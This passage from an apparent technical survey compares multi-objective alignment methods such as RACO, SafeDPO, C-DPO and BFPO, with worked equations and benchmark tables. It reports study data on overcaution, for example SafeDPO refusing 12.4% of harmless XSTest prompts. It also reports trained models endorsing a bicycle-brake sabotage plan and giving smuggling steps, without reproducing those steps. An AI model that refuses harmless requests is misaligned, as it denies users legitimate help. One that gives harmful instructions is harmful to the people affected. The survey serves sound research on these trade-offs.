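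In general, DPO ranks responses by how often they beat the other responses in the dataset, which social choice theorists call the Borda count. The ranking therefore depends on which other responses the dataset contains, and more labels would not fix this. In another example, the second of three responses always has the highest average reward, but DPO's top choice switches from the second to the first when the third response's share of the data rises from 2% to 4%.

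Shirali and colleagues find a loss with the correct optimum when every group labels every pair, using only the pairs on which all the groups agree. Given agreement, the odds that everyone chose A depend on the sum of the groups' reward gaps, which is the quantity needed and gives each group equal influence. In the safety example, both labels favour A with probability $0.999\times0.1$ and B with probability $0.001\times0.9$. The log of the ratio of these probabilities is 4.7, the sum of the two reward gaps, $6.9$ and $-2.2$.

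They tested the idea on Llama-3-8B with three invented groups, which preferred long, short and medium-length conversations. The implicit reward from ordinary DPO matched the average reward's ranking on 67.4% of test pairs, and the agreement-only loss raised this to 71.7%. However, this loss discards every disagreement. They prove that with more than three groups, any loss of this kind with the correct optimum must do so. Their practical alternative is to train a reward model for each group, average the rewards, relabel the pairs and then run DPO.

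Reinforcement learning doesn't avoid the problem by itself. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) shows that RLHF with one reward model trained on the pooled labels has the same optimum as DPO. Multi-objective RLHF avoids the problem by training a separate reward model for each objective before averaging.

### When two gradients conflict

Loss weighting can also cause problems before it reaches its optimum. If a model had only two parameters, every possible model would be a point on a sheet of paper. At the current point, each objective has an arrow in the direction that lowers its loss fastest, with a longer arrow for a steeper slope. In this example, the quality arrow runs 4 units east, and the safety arrow runs 1 unit west and 1 unit north.

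These arrows are 135° apart. Two gradients conflict when the angle between them is more than 90°, or equivalently when their dot product is negative. A small step along one arrow then raises the other objective's loss. With equal weights, loss weighting averages the arrows, which gives a step of 1.5 units east and 0.5 north. This lowers the quality loss but raises the safety loss, because the long quality arrow dominates the average. A step of 1 unit east and 2 north would lower both.

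With two objectives, some update direction improves both unless their gradients point in exactly opposite directions or one of them is zero. When the objectives label a pair oppositely, their DPO gradients on that pair point in exactly opposite directions, because one raises the log-ratio difference that the other lowers. Any shared improvement has to come from other pairs in the batch.

Direct measurements suggest that strong gradient conflict may be less common than expected. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one objective and then on another, and found that the gradients of the two losses were nearly perpendicular during the second stage. Even so, on HH-RLHF, training on harmlessness after helpfulness cut the average implicit reward gap for helpfulness by 69%, so an objective can evidently get worse without steady gradient conflict. On PKU-SafeRLHF, by contrast,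 training on helpfulness after harmlessness raised the harmlessness gap from 14.1 to 16.9. The measurements covered only the small matrices that LoRA fine-tuning adds and trains in place of the full network. Noise could also hide a modest conflict, because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular too.

Methods for reconciling gradients come from multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks, and their results there give reason for caution. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) found that simply summing the losses, with standard regularisation, matched or beat complex optimisers that needed more memory and time. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) reached a similar conclusion across language and vision tasks and warned that researchers often compare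 new methods with poorly tuned baselines.

*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) makes a theoretical case on the other side, identifying "gradient disagreement" as a common way for weighted sums to fail. In *AutoScale*, Yang, Ikemura and colleagues (2025) used measurements from gradient-based methods to choose fixed weights. They found that weights that work well tend to give the tasks' gradients similar magnitudes. In the drawing, that would mean giving the short safety arrow more weight.

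### AMoPO's adaptive weights

AMoPO (adaptive multi-objective preference optimisation) changes the weights during training. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *AMoPO*, also dropped the reference model, so the implicit reward is $\beta$ times a response's average log-probability per token. The loss is

$$-\sum_k \alpha_k\log\sigma\Big(\tfrac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x_k)-\tfrac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x_k)\Big)$$

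where $|y|$ is the length of a response in tokens and $x_k$ is the prompt rewritten to name objective $k$ and include a score for it. To set the weight $\alpha_k$, AMoPO takes the mean and variance of the probabilities the model gives to the tokens under prompt $x_k$. It draws a random number from a normal distribution with that mean and variance, then uses a softmax to turn the numbers for all objectives into positive weights that sum to 1.

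The means are probabilities between 0 and 1, so the softmax typically gives the objectives similar weights. Means of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 give weights of 30%, 33% and 37%, before the random draw adds variation. Objectives on which the model is more confident get slightly more weight, but confidence isn't the same as importance, and a harder objective may need more weight.

AMoPO's published loss also uses the same preferred response in every term and changes only the prompt. If that response is more helpful but less correct, the correctness term still raises its probability relative to the other response. The loss therefore contains no opposing labels for AMoPO to resolve.

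Liu and colleagues used AMoPO to train Qwen2.5 models on HelpSteer2 for helpfulness, correctness and instruction-following. On AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 instructions with GPT-4o as the judge, the 14-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4's answers 63.9% of the time, compared with 59.0% for the best competing method and 55.7% for MODPO. AMoPO with fixed equal weights reached 63.6%, so almost none of its lead at this size came from adapting the weights.

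| Model size | Change on AlpacaEval 2 | Change on Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | +0.9 | −0.8 |
| 14 billion | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| 32 billion | +4.0 | +3.6 |

The table shows how many percentage points the win rate changed when adaptive weights replaced equal ones. Arena-Hard is a set of 500 harder prompts. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at identifying which direction to improve in. That could be right, but the evidence is the results for one model.

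### RACO's corrected gradient

RACO (reward-free alignment for conflicting objectives) works on the gradients themselves. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, adapted it from conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), a method from multi-task learning. Each training step starts with the gradient $g_i$ of each objective's DPO loss on a small batch, and then proceeds as follows:

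1. **Weighted gradient.** Compute $g_0=\sum_i w_i g_i$. Loss weighting would use this as the update.
2. **Correction.** Choose non-negative coefficients $p_i$ that sum to 1 and minimise $G_p\cdot g_0+c\,\|g_0\|\,\|G_p\|$, where $G_p=\sum_i p_i g_i$ and $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1. Among all updates within a distance $c\|g_0\|$ of $g_0$, this finds the one that most helps whichever objective gains least.
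3. **Clipping.** Cap each coefficient at the user's weight, so that $\tilde p_i=\min(p_i,w_i)$, and form $\tilde G=\sum_i\tilde p_i g_i$.
4. **Update.** Move the parameters against $g_0+c\,\|g_0\|\,\tilde G/\|\tilde G\|$.

In the drawing, equal weights give a step of 1.5 units east and 0.5 north. The second step of the procedure puts the whole correction on safety. With $c=0.5$, the corrected step is about 0.94 units east and 1.06 north, and both losses fall. With $c=0.4$, it is 1.05 east and 0.95 north, and the safety loss still rises slightly, so a small $c$ may reduce a conflict without removing it.

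Chen and colleagues add clipping to CAGrad. Without it, the correction can favour an objective to which the user gave a low weight. Their toy example has two fully conflicting objectives with weights of 0.05 and 0.95, and CAGrad initially puts 69% of the correction on the first. That correction points partly against the weighted gradient, with a cosine of −0.46. Clipping caps the first coefficient at 0.05, which raises the cosine to 0.98.

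| Weighted loss | Loss weighting | CAGrad | RACO |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| After 1 step | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| After 100 steps | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

RACO leads after one step mainly because its correction points in almost the same direction as the weighted gradient, which lengthens the step. After 100 steps, loss weighting has the lowest weighted loss. The minimum for this problem is 0.20.

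Clipping also has no effect when the correction lies wholly on one objective, because capping that objective's coefficient only shortens $\tilde G$, and the update then rescales it to the same length as before. An objective with a weight of 0.05 could still receive the entire correction.

### What RACO's guarantee implies

Chen and colleagues prove that any point RACO converges to is a critical point of the weighted loss, where its gradient $g_0$ is zero. They also prove that the point is Pareto-critical, meaning that no small change to the parameters would lower every loss at once. The correction is at most $c$ times as long as $g_0$, and $c$ is less than 1, so it can never cancel $g_0$. The updates can therefore stop only where $g_0$ is zero, which is also where loss weighting stops.

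A critical point of a weighted sum of losses with positive weights is always Pareto-critical, because any direction that lowered every loss would also lower the sum. Pareto-criticality is therefore not an advantage over loss weighting. RACO also averages probabilities, as loss weighting does. On the pair with probabilities of 0.999 and 0.1, its optimum is still −0.16, which favours the less safe response.

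Any benefit must come from the path training takes or the critical point it reaches. Both could matter, because a large network's loss has many critical points and developers usually stop training before reaching one. A path that improves both objectives early could therefore give a better model, but the theorem doesn't show that this happens. It also assumes exact gradients, while real training uses noisy estimates from small batches, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theorem for that case.

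A second theorem shows that, with two objectives and a small enough step size, clipped CAGrad guarantees at least as large a decrease in the weighted loss per step as unclipped CAGrad, and usually a larger one. The theorem does not compare clipping with loss weighting.

### RACO on summaries and safety

Chen and colleagues first trained Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B on 92,858 pairs of Reddit summaries. People had labelled which summary in each pair was better, and the shorter one counted as more concise. In 60% of the pairs, the better summary was the longer one. When quality and conciseness had unequal weights, loss weighting and AMoPO generally improved the more heavily weighted objective at the other's expense, while RACO improved both. RACO also had the best Pareto front on both models across five weightings.

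The score for each objective was the average of $\sigma(\log\pi_\theta(y^+)-\log\pi_\theta(y^-))$ over 2,000 held-out pairs, where $y^+$ is the response preferred on that objective. On a pair with opposed labels, the quality and conciseness scores add up to 1, so no model can raise their total. RACO's better front must therefore come from the pairs on which the labels agree. It seems to be better at learning what the two objectives have in common, which is useful, but it doesn't reduce the conflict between detail and brevity in a summary.

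This score also measures the probabilities of existing summaries, not the quality of new ones. In a further experiment, models generated summaries for 2,000 posts, and two automated scorers rated their quality and faithfulness to the source. RACO again had the better Pareto front, especially when the objectives were weighted unequally.

The safety experiments used BeaverTails and both instruction-tuned and base versions of Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B. The base models first learned to answer questions through supervised fine-tuning. GPT-5.1, instructed to put harmlessness first, compared RACO's answers with those of AMoPO and loss weighting.

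The results depended on the weights:

- With 80% of the weight on helpfulness, RACO won between 53.0% and 76.5% of comparisons, depending on the model and the competing method.
- With equal weights, the range was 47.0% to 71.1%, and three of the eight win rates were below 50%.
- With 20% on helpfulness, three win rates were between 43.4% and 47.6%, on the base version of Qwen3 and the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3. The highest on the instruction-tuned Qwen3 was 78.9%.

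Each percentage corresponds to a whole number of wins out of 166. If that was the number of test prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of almost 8 points, so the results near 50% show no clear difference, while those above 70% show a clear one. Chen and colleagues attribute the low win rates to the judge's emphasis on harmlessness. When harmlessness had a high weight, RACO's answers were slightly less harmless but much more helpful than those of the other methods.

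In one sample, a user wrote about planning to break someone's bicycle brakes. With 80% of the weight on helpfulness, the AMoPO model called it a great plan, and the model trained with loss weighting advised against it but suggested that the other person might be new to bike maintenance. The RACO model said not to do it and proposed talking to the person or reporting the behaviour.

The advantage comes with another setting to tune, $c$. Chen and colleagues used $c=0.4$ for the instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, 0.7 for the instruction-tuned Gemma and 0.8 for the base models. In a narrower test on Qwen3, values from 0.35 to 0.45 gave similar results. Clipping helped most when the objectives were weighted 0.8 and 0.2, where the unclipped correction strongly favoured the less important objective.

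### MGDA-Decoupled

RACO starts from the user's weights and corrects the result. The multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) instead looks for a direction that improves every objective, without using weights from the user. It chooses non-negative coefficients that sum to 1 and make the combined gradient as short as possible. If this combined gradient isn't zero, a small step against it lowers every loss.

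The drawback is that short gradients get large coefficients. An objective that is nearly solved has a small gradient, so it can take almost all the weight and stall progress on the rest. Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026), in *MGDA-DECOUPLED*, divide each gradient by its loss before choosing the coefficients:

$$\min_{c_1,\dots,c_k\ge0}\Big\|\sum_i c_i\,\frac{\nabla\mathcal{L}_i}{\mathcal{L}_i}\Big\|\qquad\text{with}\quad \sum_i c_i=1$$

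The method then applies the coefficients to the original gradients, which is why it is called "decoupled". Suppose two perpendicular gradients have lengths 1 and 3. If both losses are 1, the coefficients are 0.9 and 0.1. If the second loss is 3 instead, the rescaled gradients are equally long and each objective gets 0.5. A high loss with a shallow slope suggests that an objective is far from its optimum, so the method gives it more weight.

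However, decoupling weakens MGDA's guarantee. The coefficients give a shared direction for the rescaled gradients, but the update applies them to the original gradients, which can give a different direction when the losses differ. For example, if the losses are 0.6 and 0.3 and their gradients are $(0.6, 0)$ and $(-0.15, 0.15)$, the coefficients are 0.4 and 0.6. The combined gradient is then $(0.15, 0.09)$, and a small step against it raises the second loss. This can't happen at the start of DPO training, when every loss is 0.69, but it can once the losses differ.

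Vári-Kakas and colleagues illustrate their method with a two-parameter problem in which both losses have their minimum at the same point, but one is much steeper. The method came within 0.01 of that point in 265 steps, while equal weights took 1,201 and ordinary MGDA stalled. Because the same point is best for both objectives, the problem tests speed and involves no final trade-off.

The language-model experiments used UltraFeedback, with separate pairs for each of its four criteria. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with the highest-scoring response in the dataset. The table shows Gemma-2-2b's net win rates (wins minus losses, in percentage points).

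| Training method | Instruction-following | Honesty | Helpfulness | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGDA-Decoupled | 6.6 | 5.6 | 19.4 | 12.2 |
| Loss weighting, equal weights | 5.9 | 5.2 | 19.1 | 11.9 |
| DPO on summed scores | 4.7 | 6.0 | 16.9 | 11.1 |
| No further training | 4.7 | 5.1 | 17.7 | 11.3 |

In a separate judgment of overall quality, MGDA-Decoupled raised the net win rate by 2.3 points over the original model, the only statistically significant gain among the methods tested. But equal weights came within 0.3 to 0.7 points of it on every objective. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, all the methods improved overall quality significantly, with MGDA-Decoupled gaining 4.7 points. Equal weights trailed it there by at most 1.4 points on any objective.

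Vári-Kakas and colleagues take their method's consistent lead over equal weights as a sign that it gets closer to the Pareto front. But the significance tests compared each method only with the original model, and leads this small could easily be noise. DPO on summed scores, which trains on one composite ranking, did worse than equal weights on three of the four objectives. For these models, keeping the labels separate may have mattered more than how the gradients were combined.

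The method also had little conflict to resolve because UltraFeedback's objectives are compatible, especially as all the pairs come from the same pool of responses. Vári-Kakas and colleagues add that DPO itself can dampen conflicts, because all the losses share a pull towards the reference model, and they used a fairly high $\beta$ of 0.5 to keep training stable. They expect larger gains for objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness, which they did not test. Choosing the coefficients added negligible computation with four objectives, so such a test would need little more computation than loss weighting on the same data.

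## Treating safety as a constraint instead of a weight

It is hard to tell in advance what a safety weight of 0.4 will do to a model's behaviour. The alternative is to decide how much harm is acceptable and maximise quality within that limit. With $c(x,y)$ for a response's harm score and $C$ for the limit, the problem becomes

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\qquad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[c(x,y)]\le C$$

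Dai and colleagues used this formulation in Safe RLHF. A limit has to be set on an absolute scale, but comparisons between responses give only relative scores. They therefore trained their harm model on safe/unsafe labels as well as comparisons, so that a positive score means "unsafe". Safe RLHF solves the problem with reinforcement learning, while the methods below use losses similar to DPO's or weighted fine-tuning.

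### From a limit back to a weight

The standard way to solve such a problem is to charge a price $\lambda\ge 0$ for each unit of harm above the limit. This gives the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[r-\lambda c]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\lambda C$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, the last term is a constant, and the rest is the usual KL-regularised objective with $r-\lambda c$ as the reward. Its solution is

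$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\Big(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The remaining step is to find $\lambda$. By the covariance rule, average harm changes with $\lambda$ at a rate of $-\mathrm{Var}(c)/\beta$, so raising $\lambda$ never increases average harm. If the model already meets the limit $C$ at $\lambda=0$, the constraint has no effect. Otherwise, the right $\lambda$ is the one at which average harm equals $C$.

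The constrained optimum is therefore also the optimum for a weighted sum, with weights of $1/(1+\lambda)$ for quality and $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ for safety, and with $\beta$ divided by $1+\lambda$. A developer who guessed these weights would get the same model. The advantage of the constraint is that the developer chooses a level of harm, and the procedure adjusts the weight to suit the model and data.

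### A limit on the average and a ban

A limit on average harm lets very safe responses offset unsafe ones. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this limit with a ban, which requires $c(x,y)\le 0$ for every response the model can give. The table uses the four possible answers from the section on myopic optimisation, with $\beta=1$ and the harm score equal to minus the safety score. It shows how often the best model gives each answer when harm is not limited, when average harm may not exceed 0, and when unsafe answers are banned.

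| Response | Quality | Harm | Quality only | Average limit | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed but unsafe | 3 | 2 | 70% | 49% | 0% |
| Useful and safe | 2 | −2 | 26% | 45% | 84% |
| Refusal | −1 | −3 | 1% | 3% | 4% |
| Poor | 0 | 0 | 3% | 4% | 11% |
| *Average quality* | | | 2.59 | 2.33 | 1.65 |
| *Average harm* | | | 0.84 | 0.00 | −1.81 |

The limit on average harm requires a $\lambda$ of only about 0.23, and the resulting model still gives the unsafe answer almost half the time. Each useful and safe answer has a harm score of −2, which offsets one unsafe answer. When the average is also taken over prompts, harmless answers to cooking questions can offset dangerous answers about weapons.

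A binary harm score avoids this offsetting because its average is the share of unsafe responses. In the example, reducing that share to 1% requires a $\lambda$ of 5.4, reducing it to 0.1% requires 7.7, and reducing it to zero requires an infinite $\lambda$.

The ban lowers quality somewhat but doesn't favour refusals. It removes the unsafe answer and keeps the other three in the same proportions as training on quality alone would, so the useful and safe answer remains about 20 times as likely as the refusal.

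### Constrained DPO

Constrained DPO (C-DPO) enforces an average limit without reinforcement learning. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, start with a reward model for helpfulness and another model for harm, and score every response in the dataset once. They then repeat these steps:

1. Label the response with the higher $r-\lambda c$ in each pair as preferred.
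2. Train a model on these pairs with ordinary DPO.
3. Generate four responses to each of 1,000 prompts and estimate the model's average harm.
4. Raise $\lambda$ if average harm is above the limit and lower it if it is below.

At the end, they keep the model with the highest average reward among those that met the limit.

Suppose one response scores 2 points higher on helpfulness but 4 points higher on harm. It is preferred when $\lambda$ is below 0.5 and rejected when $\lambda$ is above it, so changing $\lambda$ affects training only by reversing some conflict pairs. The proof that this procedure finds the constrained optimum assumes a large dataset with labels drawn at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities for $r-\lambda c$. To save computation, Liu and colleagues instead always label the higher-scoring response as preferred. This discards the size of the score difference, so DPO again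 has no finite gap at which to stop.

They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on BeaverTails data and set the limit at 0. $\lambda$ started at 0.5 and settled at around 0.4. The table shows average scores over five responses to each of 2,000 test prompts. Beaver-v1 is a model that Dai and colleagues trained with Safe RLHF.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 1.78 | 10.63 |
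| DPO on helpfulness | 6.16 | 12.45 |
| Beaver-v1 | 0.39 | −11.64 |
| C-DPO, $\lambda=1$ | 2.90 | −9.47 |
| C-DPO, $\lambda=0.4$ | 4.26 | −0.58 |

The model with $\lambda=0.4$ met the limit and was more helpful than Beaver-v1, but a limit of 0 on the average harm score was too weak a definition of safety. The model's harm scores had a standard deviation of 16.7. If they were roughly normally distributed, almost half of its responses would have been unsafe, compared with about a fifth at $\lambda=1$. Liu and colleagues confirm that it gave more harmful responses than the $\lambda=1$ model. In one sample, it answered a question about smuggling with practical steps, while the $\lambda=1$ model described customs paperwork.

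Some of C-DPO's lead over Beaver-v1 could reflect overoptimisation, because the models that labelled C-DPO's training pairs also scored the test responses. Beaver-v1 also started from a different model, which weakens the comparison further.

### One objective after the other

Stepwise methods first train a model for helpfulness and then use it as the reference model for safety training. In theory, this leads to the same place as training on the combined reward:

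$$\pi_1\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta},\qquad \pi_2\propto\pi_1\,e^{-\lambda c/\beta}\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{(r-\lambda c)/\beta}$$

Each stage multiplies the probabilities by an exponential factor, and the order of multiplication doesn't matter. The second stage can be ordinary DPO on harmlessness pairs, with $\pi_1$ as the reference model and $\beta/\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. No stage needs a separate reward model or pairs with both labels, so the method suits datasets such as HH-RLHF.

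Wachi, Tran and colleagues developed this idea in 2024 as SACPO (stepwise alignment for constrained policy optimisation). *Sequential Preference Optimization* (2024) extends sequential training to more objectives, with a loss designed to preserve alignment on earlier objectives while the model learns the next one.

In practice, errors from the first stage carry over into the second. Suppose an unsafe answer is 1 point better on quality and 2 points more harmful than a safe one, with $\beta=0.1$ and $\lambda=1$. The first stage should raise the log-odds of the unsafe answer by 10, and the second should lower them by 20, for a net change of −10. If the first stage raises them by 25 instead, as DPO can when each pair has only one label, a perfect second stage still leaves them 5 above their starting point. The second loss measures changes only from $\pi_1$, so it can't correct the overshoot.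 The second stage can also damage what the model learned in the first, as *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* found for helpfulness on HH-RLHF.

A developer using a stepwise method also still has to choose $\lambda$, or an equivalent value of $\beta$ for the second stage. Another option is to work it out before training. Substituting $\pi_\lambda$ into the Lagrangian gives

$$g(\lambda)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x[\log Z_\lambda(x)]+\lambda C$$

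where $Z_\lambda$ is an average of $e^{(r-\lambda c)/\beta}$ over the reference model's responses. The best $\lambda$ minimises $g$, so a developer can estimate it from scored samples of the reference model. This avoids C-DPO's repeated training runs, but the estimate is poor if the optimal model relies on responses that the reference model rarely gives.

### MOPO's lower bounds

MOPO (multi-objective preference optimisation) maximises one primary objective while keeping the others above minimum levels. In *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) measure each objective by how often the model's responses would beat those in the dataset. A developer might maximise helpfulness while requiring the model's responses to be more harmless than the dataset's at least 60% of the time.

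Estimates of these win rates from a finite dataset contain errors, which matter more in a constraint than in the objective being maximised. Improving helpfulness mostly depends on identifying the better responses, but if the method overestimates harmlessness, it may accept a model that violates the limit. MOPO therefore uses a pessimistic estimate, reweighting the data to minimise the estimated win rate on the secondary objective while staying within a set KL divergence from the original weighting. It then requires that estimate to meet the minimum level. For example, a model with an ordinary estimate of 62% and a pessimistic estimate of 57% fails a 60% requirement.

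The solution again has the form of a weighted sum, this time of win rates, with one multiplier for each constraint. MOPO trains the language model by supervised fine-tuning on responses from the dataset, giving more weight to those the solution favours.

In the practical version, the algorithm resets the minimum levels at regular intervals to a fraction of what an earlier version of the model achieved. With a fraction of 0.9, a model at 60% gets a minimum of 54%. If it falls to that level, the next minimum is 48.6%. The rule limits how fast an objective can decline, but it doesn't guarantee a permanent level of safety.

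Agnihotri and colleagues tested MOPO on five models, from the small phi-1.5 to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. With helpfulness as the primary objective and harmlessness constrained, the Llama model trained with MOPO scored 0.48 and 0.46 on normalised rewards. MODPO scored 0.32 and 0.33, and PARM, which takes the user's preferred weighting as an input, scored 0.40 and 0.42.

MOPO's advantage was less clear in other experiments. On Mistral-7B, PARM was slightly more helpful than MOPO and equally harmless. With three objectives on another 7-billion-parameter model, MOPO scored higher than PARM on helpfulness (0.39 to 0.31) and humour (0.22 to 0.17), but lower on harmlessness (0.17 to 0.23). These results conflict with the claim in the paper's abstract that MOPO "Pareto-dominate[s]" the competing methods.

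In a test with limits on response length, the model's mean length stayed within each required range. But MOPO constrains only averages, so individual responses could still be too long or too short. Similarly, a limit on average harm could still allow individual responses that are too harmful.

### SafeDPO

SafeDPO aims for a ban. It replaces the reward of every unsafe response with minus infinity, like a safety gate with an unlimited penalty. The optimal model is then

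$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta} & \text{if } y \text{ is safe}\\[2mm] 0 & \text{if } y \text{ is unsafe}\end{cases}$$

This requires the reference model to give safe responses at least some minimum probability on every prompt. A refusal with that probability is enough.

The training data consist of pairs labelled for helpfulness, plus a safe or unsafe label for each response. Under the new reward, a safe response beats an unsafe one with probability 1, so Kim and colleagues can build the required preferences by editing the dataset:

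- If the preferred response is safe, keep the pair as it is.
- If only the preferred response is unsafe, swap the two.
- If both are unsafe, discard the pair.

Ordinary DPO on the edited pairs needs no reward model, harm model or sampling during training. It also makes better use of DPO's tendency to widen the gap between preferred and rejected responses without limit. An infinite gap is the correct target when one response is safe and the other is unsafe, though it is still overfitting when both are safe.

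SafeDPO also adds a margin $\Delta$ to pairs with one safe and one unsafe response:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta[h_\theta(y_w)-h_\theta(y_l)]-(u_l-u_w)\Delta\big)\Big]$$

Here $u$ is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one, and the expectation is over the edited pairs. The margin doesn't move the optimum, since subtracting a finite number from an infinite gap leaves it infinite, but it changes how fast the model approaches that optimum. With $\Delta=10$, the setting in the main experiments, the gradient's weight on a pair with one safe and one unsafe response starts at almost 1 instead of 0.5. At $\beta=0.1$, the weight falls to 0.5 only when the log-ratio difference reaches 100.

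The theory is as idealised as DPO's, and the loss doesn't directly control responses outside the dataset. Discarding the pairs in which both responses are unsafe may also remove some of the most dangerous prompts from the data.

### Results for SafeDPO

Kim and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model on about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. On the test prompts, a separate harm model rated 97.2% of SafeDPO's responses safe, compared with 38.6% for DPO on the original helpfulness labels. Removing the pairs with an unsafe preferred response, without swapping any, gave 50.5%. SafeDPO's helpfulness score was 4.9, on a scale where the supervised starting model scored 0 and helpfulness-only DPO scored 10. Models from 1.5 to 13 billion parameters had similar safety rates, between 95.5% and 97.9%.

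The swap seems to matter more than the margin. SafeDPO without a margin was about as safe as Safe RLHF, while adding the margin to helpfulness-only DPO raised its safety rate only to 51.6%. However, DPO on harmlessness labels came fairly close to SafeDPO once it had the same margin, with 93.9% of its responses safe and a helpfulness score of 3.4. Helpfulness declined when the margin was very large ($\Delta=50$).

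Human evaluation produced different results for helpfulness. Five annotators rated two responses from each model to 100 questions and were instructed to ignore safety when judging helpfulness.

| Model | Rated safe | Rated helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 43.0% | 86.8% |
| Safe RLHF | 93.2% | 49.7% |
| SafeDPO | 94.3% | 49.9% |

SafeDPO had scored higher than its starting model on automated measures of helpfulness, but the annotators found it much less helpful. Kim and colleagues attribute this disagreement to different definitions of helpfulness. Many of the questions ask for something harmful, and a model that declines will look unhelpful to an annotator told to ignore safety. The human ratings support the claim that SafeDPO can match Safe RLHF with much simpler training, but not the claim that it preserves helpfulness.

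XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts, is a better measure of unnecessary caution. GPT-5.1 judged the responses, counting partial refusals of harmless prompts as refusals.

| Training method | Harmless prompts refused | Safe responses to unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness | 0% | 14.5% |
| DPO on harmlessness | 4.0% | 81.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
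| SACPO | 2.4% | 86.0% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

SafeDPO gave 28 fewer unsafe responses than SACPO but refused 25 more harmless prompts. Whether that is a good trade-off depends on the application. The comparison used a publicly released SACPO model, so the two models' training may have differed in other ways too.

Kim and colleagues attribute the extra refusals to the ban, which they think makes the model cautious when a harmless prompt resembles a dangerous one. The ideal solution doesn't require this caution, since it never penalises a safe answer. The refusals more likely come from how the network generalises, as in the fine-tuning experiments where models learned to refuse anything that resembled their harmful training prompts.

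### BFPO's ranking of responses

Bi-factorial preference optimisation (BFPO) keeps the pairs that SafeDPO discards. *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Torr and colleagues, 2024) ranks responses in four groups, from best to worst: safe and helpful, safe but unhelpful, unsafe and unhelpful, and unsafe but helpful. Unsafe but helpful responses come last because detailed harmful instructions do more damage than vague ones.

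The loss turns this ranking into a numerical target for each pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BFPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(h_\theta(y_{+})-h_\theta(y_{-})-\frac{g}{\tau}\Big)^2\Big],\qquad g=\tfrac32 s_{+}-\tfrac12 s_{-}-\alpha$$

Here $y_+$ is the more helpful response, $y_-$ is the less helpful one, $s$ is 1 if a response is safe and 0 otherwise, and $\tau$ plays the role of $\beta$. The experiments use $\alpha=0.5$, which gives the following targets.

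| More helpful response | Less helpful response | $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 1 |
| Safe | Safe | 0.5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | −0.5 |
| Unsafe | Safe | −1 |

A negative target trains the model to favour the less helpful response. All the targets are finite, as in IPO, so BFPO strongly discourages unsafe responses but doesn't ban them. Zhang and colleagues prove that without the shift $\alpha$, the loss has the same optimum as RLHF with a reward that multiplies a safety term by a helpfulness term. The proof assumes that the pairs come from the model being trained, but the experiments mostly used existing datasets.

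Mistral-7B was trained on 30,000 helpfulness examples from UltraFeedback and 30,000 safety examples from PKU-SafeRLHF. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and the share of harmless responses to prompts that try to elicit harmful content.

| Training method | AlpacaEval 2 | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness data only | 11.0% | 62.9% |
| DPO, safety data only | 4.3% | 96.9% |
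| DPO, both datasets | 14.7% | 39.7% |
| IPO, both datasets | 13.2% | 89.8% |
| BFPO | 13.3% | 95.2% |
| BFPO, no shift or balanced batches | 15.6% | 88.8% |

BFPO was almost as safe as DPO trained only on safety data, and three times as helpful. But IPO, which has a similar squared loss but no special ranking, achieved most of the improvement over DPO. BFPO's higher safety rate depended on drawing equal numbers of examples from the two datasets and on setting $\alpha$ to 0.5. Without these choices, it was slightly less safe than IPO, though more helpful.

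The ranking may have helped more in a second experiment. Zhang and colleagues used Zephyr-7B, a model already trained with DPO, to generate responses to harmful prompts, and kept about 1,500 examples where it had produced harmful content. Training the model on these examples raised its share of harmless responses from 62.9% to 88.8% with BFPO, compared with 74.4% with DPO and 72.8% with IPO. Helpfulness also rose slightly. A classifier labelled the data for safety and another model ranked helpfulness, so no human labelling was involved.

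### Criticisms and repairs in 2026

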